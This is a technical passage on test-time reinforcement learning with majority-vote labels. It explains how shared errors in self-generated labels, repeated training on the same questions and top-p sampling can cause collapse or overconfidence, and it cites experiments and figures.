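Majority voting can reinforce a misconception that most of a model's solutions share. If a model always misses the negative root of an equation, it will get many different questions wrong in the same way, and each vote will reward that error. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex tasks the majority may reflect a systematic bias. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote from round to round, and uses an external tool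 to check answers before the model learns from them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels for answers to avoid. Requiring stronger agreement helps when votes are divided, but it does not filter out a misconception that nearly every solution shares.

Coherent errors are both more frequent and more damaging on harder questions. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of only 0.0066 for the true gradients on questions where the vote was wrong, less than a third of the figure for the other questions. If the errors have an alignment of 0.001, misdirection is at least about 0.09 times the true update when 40% of the votes are wrong and the true gradients have an alignment of 0.022. The minimum rises to 0.35 times the true update when 90% of the votes are wrong and the true gradients have an alignment of 0.0066.

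Shafayat and colleagues found that training on easier questions delayed the collapse. They kept only the one-third of their training problems on which the model's votes agreed most, a selection that requires no true answers. Accuracy then kept improving through several passes and came close to the level reached by training on all the problems with true answers.

Repetition matters because a wrong label on the same question pushes the model in roughly the same direction each time. Suppose a model sees 7,200 questions, each contributing an unrelated error of length 1. The total error is about √7,200, or 85. If the model sees 30 questions 240 times each, and each question's error stays the same, the total is about 240 × √30, or 1,315. The useful signal is the same in both cases, so repetition makes the total error about 15 times as large relative to the signal.

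Real errors, however, change during training. Once all the model's solutions to a question give the same answer, every reward equals the average, and training on that question no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is why training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause a collapse. Accuracy levelled off and stayed high, even though the model came to give a single answer to each problem.

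The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that repeated training on the same questions is not enough to cause collapse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 6.1% to 17.4% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, while the weaker model collapsed after the same number of passes over the same problems. The stronger model had some correct majority answers to learn from. Failure does not require a small set of questions either, since the weaker model's accuracy also fell on the 1,351 multiple-choice questions. The same letter can be the wrong answer to many of those questions, so a growing preference for that letter would be a coherent error.

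The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed is an extreme case. If one stock answer wins the vote on several questions, training on those votes makes it more probable on other questions, until it wins there as well. Their batches contained only 16 questions, so errors had less chance to cancel within each update, although they can also cancel over successive updates. Measuring the alignment of the errors before and during such a collapse would test this explanation, but Wilson and colleagues' measurements end too early.

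A test by Rahman and colleagues supports the view that a model's own errors can be harmless. They replaced true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answers, which should be more coherent than random errors. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were replaced. Llama models got worse once about 50% were replaced, and on mathematics they fitted the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones.

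These labels stayed fixed during training, which may have helped. Shafayat and colleagues likewise found that majority votes from a frozen copy of the original model made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. A frozen labeller doesn't pick up the student's new mistakes, but its labels also don't improve as the student does. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, frozen labels delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current labels.

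### What repeated self-training does to confidence

A model's confidence can become less useful even when its accuracy holds up. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Qwen3-1.7B trained on its own answers to 3,000 general-knowledge questions, without voting or selection. Over five rounds, its confidence rose while its accuracy hardly changed. On a separate test, accuracy among the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

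Self-training does not have to cause this. If a model learns from answers sampled exactly from its own probabilities, the average gradient is zero, as He and colleagues had argued for translation. The experiment did not meet this condition, because the model trained on each answer twice and sampled with top-p, a common setting that ignores the least likely words at each step. With top-p at 0.95, a word with a probability of at least 0.95 is always chosen. At the start, 73% of the words were chosen this way, and after five rounds 90% were, so the setting had more effect as the model became more certain.

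The table shows how much of the original entropy, or variety, remained in the model's answers after four rounds.

| Passes over each answer | Sampling | Entropy remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Two | top-p | 40% |
| Two | exact | 54% |
| One | top-p | 79% |
| One | exact | 101% |

Each row with exact sampling comes from a single run. Two passes over half the answers left only 60%, so the benefit of a single pass does not come only from training less. Repetition therefore caused most of the sharpening, and top-p sampling caused the rest.

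Majority voting rewards agreement directly, but vote share can also rise when a model trains on true answers, so a rise does not prove that the model is learning from wrong labels. When Wilson and colleagues trained on true answers, the average share of the most common answer rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, while that answer was correct on between about 32% and 40% of questions throughout. A vote-share threshold chosen at the start would accept more and more labels without a matching improvement in the accuracy of the most common answers.

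In the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, rescaling the probabilities after each round corrected most of the overconfidence. The rescaling used no labels, only a temperature chosen to restore the average entropy of the calibrated starting model. Replacing half the model's answers with reference answers overcorrected, leaving its confidence 19 points below its accuracy. In a single run, keeping only the more confident half of its answers, as the classic self-training loop would, left the model 4.6 points overconfident. Keeping a random half instead left confidence and accuracy within 0.3 points of each other on average.
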